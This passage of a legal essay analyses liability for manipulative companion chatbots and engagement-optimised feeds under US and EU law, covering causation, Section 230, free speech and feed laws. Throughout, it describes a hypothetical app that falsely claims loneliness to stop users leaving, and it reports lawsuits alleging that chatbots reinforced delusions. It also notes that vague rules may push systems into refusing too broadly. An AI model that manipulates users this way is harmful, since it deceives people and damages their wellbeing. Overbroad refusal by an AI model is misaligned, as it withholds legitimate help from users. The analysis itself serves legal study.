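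The jury's form had lines only for Meta and YouTube, whose shares had to add up to 100%. The jury therefore could not assign a share to K.G.M.'s family, or to TikTok and Snap, which had settled before the trial. For this reason, the 70/30 split does not mean that Instagram caused 70% of her depression.

The second plaintiff, R.K.C., had a weaker case on causation. Meta said he had averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook, on accounts he had opened about six months before he sued. He settled with the other companies and dropped his claims against Meta without payment. Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026) quotes the litigator Jessica Nall saying that light use makes it much harder to show that a design feature caused the harm. But the law professor Eric Goldman warned against inferring much from the dismissal,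 because both sides choose carefully which test cases reach a jury.

Statistics create another problem. Suppose again that guilt trips raise the rate of depression from 2% to 2.2%. Among a million users, 22,000 become depressed, but 20,000 of them would have become depressed anyway. If nothing else distinguishes them, the probability that the guilt trips caused any particular user's depression is

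$$\frac{2.2-2.0}{2.2} \approx 9\%$$

A civil plaintiff has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. On this evidence alone, all 22,000 would lose, even though the company made 2,000 people ill.

Plaintiffs can strengthen their case with evidence about themselves. Suppose the whole increase occurs among the most susceptible 2% of users, whose risk rises from 2% to 12%. For a depressed user in that group, the probability that the guilt trips caused the depression is 10 out of 12, or about 83%. Access to the company's data on which users respond most strongly therefore matters greatly. Transcripts also help if they show, for instance, that the user cancelled plans with friends after the app complained of being left alone.

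Juries may also be more receptive than this arithmetic suggests. Batt (2026), in *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*, argues from K.G.M.'s victory that a chatbot company may not always escape liability by blaming other parts of a plaintiff's life. This claim is modest and seems right, though Batt works for Tech Justice Law, which represents chatbot plaintiffs. But one jury's decision about social media is weak evidence of how often such a defence will fail.

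### When the user acts

In many chatbot cases, a person's act is the immediate cause of the injury. Such an act can break the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the harm, especially if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California court recognised exceptions. A negligent defendant can be liable if the negligence produced an impulse the person could not control, and a defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

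The plaintiffs in the OpenAI cases can argue that a user's suicide should not free the company from liability, because it is exactly the danger a careful company would have guarded against. This argument is stronger if the user told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, since the company's own system had then received notice of the danger.

Evidence of manipulation can help a plaintiff connect the harm to the company. The argument that the user's own act broke the chain of causation is most persuasive if the user chose that act freely. It is much less convincing if a chatbot had spent months reinforcing the user's delusions or discouraging them from confiding in anyone else. The plaintiff would still have to prove the death or illness itself.

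The link to a product's design is less direct when a user harms someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Much will depend on what each user typed, because a company can more easily foresee violence from an explicit plan than from a general grievance.

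A user's less dramatic choices, such as staying up late to talk, are unlikely to defeat a claim altogether. In California, a plaintiff's own carelessness usually reduces the damages in proportion to their share of the fault. The company would then have to explain why users should bear much of the blame for prolonged use of an app it had tuned to keep them talking.

### What nobody pays for

According to Calvert, K.G.M.'s award compensated her for emotional distress, anxiety, depression, self-harm and body dysmorphia, not for the hours she had spent on the apps. A court can take lost time into account if an injury keeps someone from working or enjoying life, but time spent on a product is not ordinarily an injury in itself.

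Compulsive use may count as an injury, since Kuhl's ruling included "social media addiction" among K.G.M.'s harms. But K.G.M. also had depression and anxiety, so the case doesn't settle whether a user could recover damages for compulsive use alone. A plaintiff who has tried and failed to quit, and has a clinician's testimony, would have a much better chance than one who only regrets their screen time.

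Changed opinions are even harder to compensate. Velez and colleagues measured a large shift in opinion after one open conversation with a chatbot. Even if the chatbot had produced that shift covertly, no participant would have lost anything a court could easily value. Many would probably agree with their new opinion and so not see themselves as victims. Similarly, if an app gradually makes someone prefer its company to that of their friends, they may report being perfectly satisfied.

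Courts can award damages when a changed belief leads to a harm they recognise, such as money lost on a disastrous investment that a chatbot persuaded someone to make. Several plaintiffs in the OpenAI cases say that ChatGPT left them with false beliefs, but the injury they allege is a delusional disorder, which is an illness. If a chatbot persuaded someone of an equally false but ordinary political belief, that person would have no comparable claim.

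Plaintiffs must usually also show that the injury was their own. In November 2026 a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over social media's effects on children's mental health (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). No one may therefore be able to sue for harm spread across a community, even if the total harm is large.

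### The new European directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whereas the 1985 directive it replaces was written for physical goods and left the status of software uncertain. A companion app already on the market when the new rules take effect stays under the old ones, but a substantial modification, such as a major update, can count as a new release.

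Liability is strict. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A company therefore could not defend itself just by saying that its chatbot had learned to guilt-trip users without anyone choosing that behaviour.

The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. According to its preamble, psychological damage should affect the victim's general state of health and be something that could require therapy or treatment. Depression can qualify, but a few minutes of guilt would not. The directive does not compensate purely economic losses, so a user cannot claim for lost time or an unwanted subscription alone.

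If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include reward signals and A/B tests. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective, though the company can rebut this. The same presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation might count as such a rule, in which case a regulator's decision that a company broke it could make private claims much easier.

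A court can presume causation if technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, but the claimant must still show that a causal link is likely. The user with a 9% chance in the calculation above would struggle to do that in Europe too.

### The four cases in court

In Case 1, the user would lose on both sides of the Atlantic because they have suffered no injury. In the American claim, the jury would answer no to the second question on the K.G.M. verdict form even if it thought the guilt trips were careless. In Case 2, the user has lost only the price of a subscription, so they would do better with a claim based on consumer law or undue influence.

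Case 3 most resembles K.G.M.'s. The depressed user could argue that a careful company would have checked how its app responded to goodbyes, and that users would not realise that months of such messages could contribute to depression. However, K.G.M. had internal documents to show what Meta knew. If this user had no similar evidence, the lack of clear research on chatbots and mental health would make it harder to prove both that the messages caused the depression and that the company should have known they were dangerous. The European directive mostly removes the second difficulty, because the user does not have to prove negligence.

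Case 4 has the clearest injury and the shortest causal chain. Taking the dose was the user's own act, but someone who asks for a dose can be expected to take it. At most, a court might reduce the damages because the user did not check the packet.

Even so, it could be hard to establish that the wrong dose was a product defect. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas and expression in a book. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in *Krone* (2021), about a newspaper's harmful health tip, and the new directive's preamble states that information is not a product. The poisoned user should therefore argue that the software was defective because it gave doses without checking them against a reliable source, not just that the dose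 it gave was wrong.

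## Do free speech and platform immunity protect influence more than injury?

A user who can prove that an app's design made them ill may still lose in an American court, because two defences can defeat a claim however serious the harm. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) stops courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that burden speech, and courts apply it to private lawsuits as well as statutes.

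Neither free speech nor platform immunity helps the maker of a faulty heater that starts a fire, because the fire doesn't depend on anyone reading or believing anything. But covert influence nearly always works through communication, such as a message, a picture or the order in which an app shows them. Someone who complains about it has to argue that a communication changed what they thought or did, and free speech law exists largely to protect communication that has those effects.

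But words can also injure people directly. The wrong dose in Case 4 poisons the user, and the company could still raise a First Amendment defence. A federal appeals court rejected product liability for the mushroom encyclopedia partly because it worried that such liability would deter people from sharing ideas. These defences protect communication. They protect influence more than injury because influence rarely takes any other form.

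### Section 230 and other people's words

If a feed shows a teenager hundreds of dieting videos and she develops an eating disorder, Section 230 normally bars her from suing over the videos, because that claim treats the platform as the publisher of other people's posts. She has a better chance if she sues over a feature that would be dangerous whatever the posts contained. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, because their claim did not depend on anyone's posts.

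Engagement features are harder to separate from posts because they deliver those posts. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits over social media addiction, ruled on the features one at a time. She let claims over weak parental controls and appearance-altering filters proceed, but held that Section 230 barred design claims over endless feeds and engagement algorithms. She also held that Section 230 protected the timing of notifications about users' posts, and that the First Amendment protected the timing of notifications containing the companies' own messages.

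California's state courts have been more willing to treat such features as design. The jury in K.G.M.'s case could consider infinite scroll and autoplay, but not the recommendation of other people's content. The same feature can therefore support a claim in state court in Los Angeles but not in Judge Gonzalez Rogers's federal court in Oakland.

According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the Ninth Circuit held on 10 August 2026 that it had no jurisdiction over Meta's appeal at that stage, because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 2,400 suits could go ahead with the Section 230 question undecided. This helps plaintiffs even if the defence eventually succeeds, because a company may have to hand over its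 internal documents first.

A chatbot's reply is much harder to describe as someone else's content. Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is its provider. When Chai's app drafts four replies and sends the one most likely to get an answer, no other user wrote any of them. The company could argue that its model learned from other people's text, but novelists also learn from other people's writing and still create their own books. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, though no appeals court appears to have settled the point.

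Some cases are less clear, such as when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word or when users write the characters themselves, as some apps allow. A user who creates a possessive girlfriend character that begs people not to leave is partly responsible for what the character says. But the company's model still composes each plea, so the company is probably partly responsible too.

### Is a ranked feed speech?

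The First Amendment can also protect a company's own expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses what to print.

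In a footnote, the Court said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion what would happen if an algorithm just showed each user whatever it predicted they would like. A feed optimised purely for engagement does this, although real feeds also apply rules about nudity or hate speech.

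California's SB 976, passed in 2024, has become the main test. It prohibits "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents, and defines them as feeds that select or rank users' posts using information about the viewer or their device. Feeds of posts from accounts the viewer has asked to follow are exempt. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and YouTube, challenged the law before it took effect. Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed rules but blocked limits on notifications at certain hours.

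In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit also refused to block the feed rules (EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*, 2025). NetChoice had challenged the provisions as a whole, so under *Moody* it had to show that their unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed their constitutional ones. The court also rejected the argument that "addictive feed" was too vague (Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Addictive Social Media Feed Ban and Default Privacy Settings*). But it ruled against a provision that would have hidden like counts from children by default, because singling out a particular kind of information made the provision "content-based". Such laws must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and most fail.

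Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, each with evidence about its own feeds. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its "expressive choices" affect all its feeds. Judge Davila disagreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on 5 August. Meta's system predicts how likely each user is to like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combines the predictions into a score. In his view, the result is "merely a mirror" of the user's own interests. A platform does not show someone a series of cat videos because its executives think cats are good. But when it removes hate speech, people at the company have judged that hate speech is bad, and SB 976 does not restrict that judgement.

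The companies replied that their employees had made an expressive choice by telling the algorithm to maximise engagement. Judge Davila was not persuaded that setting such an objective expresses a message. If appeals courts agree with him, states will have much more freedom to regulate the reward signal, which can give rise to manipulative tactics.

Judge Davila's reasoning resembles Klenk's definition of manipulation. Klenk counts influence as manipulative when the influencer picks whatever works, regardless of whether it reveals reasons. Judge Davila denies protection to a feed because it picks whatever holds people's interest, regardless of what the posts mean. On this approach, a company has a weaker claim to be speaking the less it cares about what it shows people.

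I can imagine an appeals court finding this too quick.

TikTok points out that bookshops and television networks also choose what to offer based on what their customers like. A shop assistant who recommends another thriller to a thriller reader is clearly engaging in speech, even though she is only predicting what he will enjoy. The ruling must therefore depend on the fact that nobody at the platform watches the video and forms a view of it, which means the same recommendation would lose its protection once a company automated it. Judge Davila noted that further evidence could change the outcome.

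### Where the feed laws stand

Later in August, Judge Davila also declined to suspend the feed rules during the companies' appeal, because they had not shown that complying would cause irreparable harm (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)). In September, the companies asked the appeals court to block the rules instead (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026)). There appeared to be no public report of a decision by early December.

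California went further in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed a law banning addictive feeds, endless scrolling and autoplay for children under 16. The Associated Press's *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* (2026) reports that the three companies are challenging it under the First Amendment and Section 230.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act requires parental consent for addictive feeds and night-time notifications. The state attorney general published the final rules in July (Inside Privacy, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*), and NetChoice sued in November (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). NetChoice is also challenging another New York law that makes platforms display warnings about addictive features (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*).

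| Law | What it restricts or requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 976 | Personalised feeds for minors without parental consent | The state may enforce it; the companies are appealing |
| California, SB 976 | Notifications to minors at certain hours | Judge Davila blocked this part in 2024 |
| California, SB 976 | Showing like counts to minors by default | The Ninth Circuit ruled against this part in 2025 |
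| California, 2026 law | Addictive feeds, endless scrolling and autoplay for under-16s | Due on 1 January 2027; three companies have sued |
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Addictive feeds and night-time notifications without parental consent | Due on 25 January 2027; NetChoice has sued |
| New York, warning-label law | Warnings about addictive features | NetChoice has sued |

California's feed rules have survived in court so far because they restrict how a platform ranks posts and still let children search for any post they want. Rules that restrict messages themselves have fared worse. A notification is itself a message, even if its only purpose is to bring someone back to the app.

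A law that targets harm instead of particular messages can fail too. Arkansas tried to prohibit features that platforms knew or should have known would cause specific harms to minors. A federal judge blocked the law on free speech and vagueness grounds (TechRadar's *"Unconstitutional": Federal judge blocks Arkansas social media safety law*). If a company cannot tell which features will harm children, it may remove lawful ones to be safe.

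### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

Megan Garcia's complaint against Character Technologies alleged that its app was psychologically manipulative, encouraged obsessive use and caused her son's death. The company replied that the First Amendment barred all her claims because users had a right to receive what the chatbot produced (Verfassungsblog (2025)). It compared its chatbots to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects.

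In May 2025 Judge Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output of a large language model is speech (FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). She left open whether chatbot output is protected because the case was at such an early stage, and she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech (Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*). The company asked for permission to appeal immediately, but the case later settled. No appeals court appears to have decided the question since.

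Garcia had argued that output is speech only if it reflects a human being's intention to communicate. Her lawyers cited a case in which a federal appeals court refused to consider whether a city had infringed the free speech of Blackie, a talking cat (National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). The comparison weighs against the idea that a chatbot has rights of its own, but it does little to answer the users' claim, since a person can have an interest in reading something regardless of who or what wrote it.

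Judge Davila's reasoning about feeds suggests a more precise approach. A company that writes instructions telling its chatbot not to praise terrorism has made a judgement about content, and the chatbot's replies partly express that judgement. Nobody at the company in Case 1 made such a judgement about guilt trips. The app sends them because a model predicts that they will get an answer, much as Meta's system predicts comments. But a chatbot's plea looks far more like speech than a feed's ranking does, because the plea is itself a string of words addressed to someone, while the feed ranks posts that exist anyway.

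If courts treat chatbot output as speech, the new laws on companion chatbots will be vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Washington's ban lists the forbidden messages, including ones that simulate loneliness when a child wants to leave. The list makes the ban easy to follow, but also makes it look content-based. Washington could instead forbid companies to choose replies to children by predicted engagement, a rule that would resemble California's feed rules. That would be safer constitutionally, but it would also restrict a chatbot that had learned to hold children's attention with good jokes.

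The state has a better argument when the manipulation relies on falsehood. The First Amendment does not protect fraud or misleading advertising, so a false claim of loneliness that sells a subscription, as in Case 2, has little protection. Case 1 is less clear. The state cannot punish every lie, as the Supreme Court showed in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) when it struck down a law against lying about military medals. The lead opinion made an exception for lies told to obtain money or "other valuable considerations". A user's time is valuable to a company that sells advertising, but no court appears to have applied the exception to lies told to obtain it.

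### Should the state judge persuasion?

The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free speech group, warns that if chatbot output had no protection, the government would gain "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the example of a government that ordered chatbots to recognise only two genders. A law against manipulation could be abused similarly. Charities use guilt, preachers use fear, and political campaigns use both. Philosophers disagree about which of these appeals are manipulative, so an official could find manipulation mainly in the appeals of opponents.

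This is a convincing objection to a general ban and to the view that chatbot output is never speech. It is much less convincing against a rule that prohibits false pleas to users who are leaving. Such a rule gives officials no influence over political debate, and they already decide whether advertisements are misleading. It also respects the choice of a user who, having just said goodbye, is at least trying to stop listening. In *Rowan v. Post Office* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop certain mailings, because nobody has a right to press ideas on an unwilling recipient.

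Supporters of regulation argue that covert influence does not deserve the protection that open argument gets. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, says that personalised feeds "surveil users to manipulate them into staying". One common justification for free speech is that people can weigh what they hear and answer bad arguments with better ones, but they cannot do either with an influence they do not notice. The judge in the Judas Priest case accepted a similar argument, in that he was willing to treat hidden messages as unprotected.

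The argument applies too broadly if covertness includes any influence whose workings people do not understand. Few listeners could explain why a song or a speech moves them, and the First Amendment protects emotional expression as well as reasoned argument. The argument is strongest when a message also misrepresents its purpose, as the app's claim to be lonely does, because the user then weighs a false reason.

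Evidence that covertness matters can also weaken the case for a ban. Smith and colleagues found that a chatbot had much less influence once a warning and labels revealed its tactics. Under strict scrutiny, a state has to show that a less restrictive measure would not work, and a company could argue that labels would be enough.

Mandatory labels raise their own First Amendment problems because they compel companies to speak. American courts generally allow states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product. A warning that a feature damages mental health is open to dispute while the research is unsettled. A state could more easily defend a label saying that the app chose a reply because it was likely to keep the user talking, since the company's records could confirm it.

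### How a speech defence brings harm back

A law can prohibit a technique without requiring proof that it hurt anyone, as Washington's does. But if the law restricts speech because of its content, the state has to justify it in court, usually with evidence of harm.

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) shows how much proof of harm a state may need before it can restrict speech. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, citing psychological studies that linked such games to aggression. The Supreme Court struck down the law. It held that the studies showed correlation at best, and that California needed to show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors.

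Research on companion chatbots has a similar weakness, because it has not shown that guilt trips make anyone ill. A state that defended its ban as a way to prevent depression might therefore lose, even though the ban does not mention depression. It would do better to argue that it wants to protect children from being deceived, because the chatbot's own words are direct evidence of deception. The state would still have to persuade the court that this interest is compelling when the child loses only ten minutes.

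A private plaintiff with a serious illness has an advantage because a court can see what harm the claim is meant to remedy. But illness does not by itself defeat a free speech defence. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a jury awarded damages to a soldier's father for severe distress caused by protesters picketing near his son's funeral. A federal appeals court set the award aside, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision because the protest was speech on public issues. An AI companion's private plea to one user is very different from public debate, so it should receive less protection.

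### Freedom of thought in Europe

European law protects companies less. The Digital Services Act exempts platforms from liability for illegal content that users store on them, provided the platforms do not know about it or remove it promptly once they do. A chatbot's own reply is not content stored by a user, and the exemption does not release platforms from the Act's design duties. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows proportionate restrictions for purposes such as protecting health or other people's rights. European courts tend to give states more freedom to restrict commercial speech than political speech. A company could still challenge a vague or excessive ban, but the state would not face a presumption that content-based rules are invalid.

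Europeans can also invoke the user's right to freedom of thought under Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets states limit how people manifest their beliefs but not what they think. In 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers warned that personalised, subconscious persuasion by algorithms could affect people's ability to form opinions and make decisions independently. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed in 2021 that freedom of thought includes freedom from "impermissible alteration" of one's thoughts.

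This idea fits covert influence better than the right to free expression does, because it does not depend on injury. The First Amendment restrains only governments, so an American user cannot rely on it against a companion app. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, states sometimes have a duty to protect people from private companies, which could give legislators a reason to act against manipulation that causes no illness.

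But because the right is absolute, governments could make no exception for ordinary advertising, or for a therapeutic chatbot that helps people stop smoking, if every covert influence on thought violated it. Barring only "impermissible" influence avoids that result but requires a test for which influences are permissible, and the rival definitions of manipulation give different answers. No European court appears to have applied the right to an engagement-optimised system. For now, the right is more useful as a reason to pass specific rules, such as a ban on false pleas when users say goodbye, than as a rule a judge could apply directly to Case 1.

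## What does calling it manipulation add?

Of the main legal routes for a complaint about the companion app, only the EU AI Act normally requires showing that the app used a manipulative technique or something close to one.

| Legal route | Case 1: ten more minutes | Case 2: subscription | Case 3: depression | Case 4: wrong dose | Is a finding of manipulation needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No, unless the app is likely to harm other users seriously | Unlikely | Arguable | Unlikely | Yes, or a finding that the technique was subliminal or deceptive |
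| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Arguable | Strong | Arguable; damages require proof of causation | Possible, if the company advertised the app as reliable | No |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Arguable | Strong | Strong, if the tactic is likely to make users ill | Possible | No |
| Washington and New York chatbot laws, from January 2027 | Only if the user is a minor | Only if the user is a minor | Only if the user is a minor | Unlikely | No, only proof of a listed technique or feature |
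| Injury suits like K.G.M.'s | No | No | Yes, with proof of causation | Yes, if the fault lies in the software | No |

Even under the AI Act, a finding of manipulation is not enough, because the Act also requires significant harm.

A finding can help to win a case even when the law does not require it. To see how, suppose two more apps produce the same results with different tactics. The second app keeps people talking with good jokes, and says good night when they want to leave. The third uses guilt but never lies. It tells users, correctly, that they have left early every night this week.

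Adults who stay longer on the funny app or buy a subscription have no obvious complaint under any of these laws. An adult user who becomes depressed could still sue for negligence, because the jury in K.G.M.'s case did not have to consider manipulation.

The truthful app is a better test of what the manipulation label adds, because the original app also lies. Without the lie, the FTC's deception test no longer covers Cases 1 and 2. A European regulator could no longer call the guilt trips misleading and would have to argue that they were aggressive. Much of the law that protects people from the original app therefore applies only because the app lies.

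### Harm and timing

Under the AI Act, a finding of manipulation does not make up for a lack of harm. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately counted outcomes that fall short of the Act's "significant harm", so a model could do badly in their experiments without its maker breaking the law. Cohen made a related objection to the 2021 draft, arguing that someone who manipulates voters on a large scale can damage an election without injuring any of them physically or psychologically.

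Washington's list of techniques and the European blacklist do remove the need to prove harm, but they do so by naming particular practices. Legislators can ban a practice this way whether or not it is manipulative, as they have with using a phone at the wheel.

Deception claims can already achieve much of what people hope to achieve with the manipulation label. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, according to the Associated Press's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues* reports that Meta had argued that no harm was proven and that it should pay between $345 million and $3.45 billion. The award was more than seven times the top of that range.

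Penalties like this, when charged per violation, can be very large without proof of loss. The blogger rawveg (2026) writes in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* that a jury in another New Mexico case against Meta reached $375 million by applying the maximum penalty of $5,000 to about 75,000 violations.

A regulator can also act before anyone falls ill without alleging manipulation. The AI Act covers reasonably likely harm, but the FTC's unfairness test also covers likely injury, and it would apply to the funny app too. Alleging manipulation has a practical advantage, because a regulator can find a tactic in transcripts sooner than it can find the effects on health. But this helps only under a law like Washington's, where the transcripts can provide most of the evidence. Under the AI Act, the regulator would still have to wait for evidence about harm.

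### "The user could have left"

Calling the conduct manipulation is most useful when a company argues that nobody forced the user to stay. In Case 3, the company could point out that the user accepted its terms of service and could have closed the app on any evening. Both arguments assume that the user understood what they were choosing, so they are much weaker if the user stayed because of a message whose purpose the company had not disclosed.

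A lack of complaints is also poor evidence of consent, because in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the tactic that kept people chatting longest after they said goodbye did not make them want to quit the app.

But a hidden danger can defeat the same defence even without manipulation. If the funny app's maker knew that its heaviest users were losing touch with their friends, and told nobody, those users did not knowingly accept the risk. K.G.M.'s failure-to-warn claim took this form.

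The label also helps less when the pressure is open. Suppose a user recognises the guilt trip but stays for ten minutes out of politeness. The company will say this was a free choice. It would not be manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account, but it could be on Noggle's. A court that relied on the label would have to choose between these views before it could decide how much weight to give the user's consent.

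### Punishment and remedies

Evidence of manipulation can support punitive damages, mainly because it may show what the company knew. Suppose an engineer reports that guilt trips are keeping depressed users awake, and a manager keeps the guilt trips because they improve retention. A jury could well find that the manager consciously disregarded those users' safety. It could reach the same finding if jokes, rather than guilt trips, were keeping them awake. Manipulation makes more difference if the manager told the app to lie, because that could be fraud.

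Punitive damages also can't create a claim where there is no injury. On the Los Angeles County Superior Court's verdict form for K.G.M.'s damages, jurors who set her losses at zero had to stop before the question about malice, oppression or fraud. Because the user in Case 1 has no injury, jurors would not reach that question.

Calling it manipulation can help more when someone wants to undo a contract. If guilt trips amount to undue influence, a court can cancel the subscription in Case 2 even if it was good value. Someone who subscribed because they liked the funny app's jokes has no such ground for cancelling.

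Courts can order a company to change its product without finding manipulation. In August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to limit users under 18 in New Mexico to 90 hours a month, restrict its AI chatbots and add warnings (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). He compared the platforms to factories and the harm to children to pollution. The legal basis was public nuisance (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*), which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public. Meta said it would appeal, and the order set no deadline for the changes.

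The limit of ninety hours a month works out to three hours a day, so a child could spend ten extra minutes on an app every night without coming near it. The order, as quoted by rawveg, also gave no relief relating to "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". Meta can therefore keep ranking posts as before, as long as children spend less time looking at them.

A finding about a particular tactic might have given the judge something more precise to prohibit. A court can check whether an app still pleads with users who say goodbye, but it would struggle to check whether a feed has become less harmful. Any benefit would come from how specific the finding is, though, rather than from calling the tactic manipulation. The FTC's settlement made Amazon change the wording of a button, even though no count in the case was for manipulation.

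### Naming the wrong

In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to test whether it could change the emotions they expressed, and it did. Sunstein recalls that the experiment caused widespread alarm because people saw that a platform could manipulate its users' feelings if it wanted to. Very few of those users could have proved an injury, but people objected mainly to the idea of a company adjusting users' moods without telling them.

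"Manipulation" describes the complaint better than "harm" does. If one person can wrong another without harming them, the law has a reason to recognise that wrong by name. A court that found only that a privacy notice was misleading would not have addressed the manipulation.

People can condemn manipulation without a legal finding. The FTC's chairman accused Amazon of manipulating consumers, though the agency never had to prove that in its case. *Epilogue* (Sunstein, 2025) proposes that social norms should condemn manipulation in general, while the law should deal only with the most egregious cases. This seems sensible, since public criticism doesn't have to be as precise as a fine.

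It is also less clear who is to blame when nobody chose the tactic. The fairest criticism of the company in Case 1 may be that it never checked how its app responded when users said goodbye, which is better described as careless than manipulative.

### What the label costs

Bengio and colleagues report that even specialists disagree about what counts as harmful manipulation, and companies that fear a vague rule may make their systems refuse too much. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026), which tests whether AI agents will help users manipulate other people, warns that systems that refuse too broadly withhold support from victims. If someone asked an AI companion how to respond to a partner's guilt trips, a crude filter might block the answer.

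Calling it manipulation also leads to disputes over intent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that AI systems can mislead people with accurate statements, and that the AI Act is highly unlikely to cover this because its ban is limited to intentional manipulation. The European Commission thinks the ban can cover a tactic that no human intended, so an app that misleads users with accurate statements may be using a prohibited technique. Until a court decides, a company can spend much of a case arguing about the word "purposefully" instead of what its app did.

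Manipulation is also hard to prove. Leiser (2024), in *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act*, distinguishes dark patterns that are visible on the screen from those buried in a system's architecture, which take technical expertise to find. Leiser divides the ban on manipulation into six elements. It is usually easy to prove that a company has released an AI system, but the other five are open to dispute. If a regulator had an 80% chance of proving each of them, and these chances were independent, the chance of proving all five would be

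$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

One good A/B test could support several elements at once, so the chances are not really independent. But each element gives the company another way to win, whereas a blacklist leaves it very few.

When an app makes false statements, alleging manipulation as well often adds a dispute about definitions without adding a remedy. The allegation matters most when the app's statements are true, but in those cases manipulation is also hardest to distinguish from an unwelcome reminder.

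Emphasising manipulation could also disadvantage people who were harmed without being manipulated. The poisoned user in Case 4 has a far worse injury than the user in Case 1, but the story is less sinister. The AI Act reserves its highest fines for prohibited practices, and a mistake about a dose probably isn't one. If regulators choose cases by how disturbing the tactic sounds, they may investigate a chatbot that discourages users from leaving ahead of one that gives incorrect medical advice.

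For the same reason, compensation should not depend on whether we call the conduct manipulation. Someone who becomes depressed needs the same treatment whether the app that caused it used guilt or jokes. A company that manipulated its user may deserve a larger penalty, but a user who was not manipulated can be just as ill.

### A right not to be manipulated

In the 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI*, Sunstein compares a right not to be manipulated with the right to privacy. Privacy was a fairly new legal idea around 1900, and lawmakers worked out its details later. He would begin with people who lose money or time without clearly realising it. For example, someone who agreed to a monthly payment because the term was hard to see should be able to get out of the contract.

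The interviewer, economist Tyler Cowen, objected that this is fraud, which the law already covers. Sunstein replied that it is only "almost like fraud", because the customer can read the term. In *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein (2022) also stresses that the worst manipulation may not count as fraud or deception.

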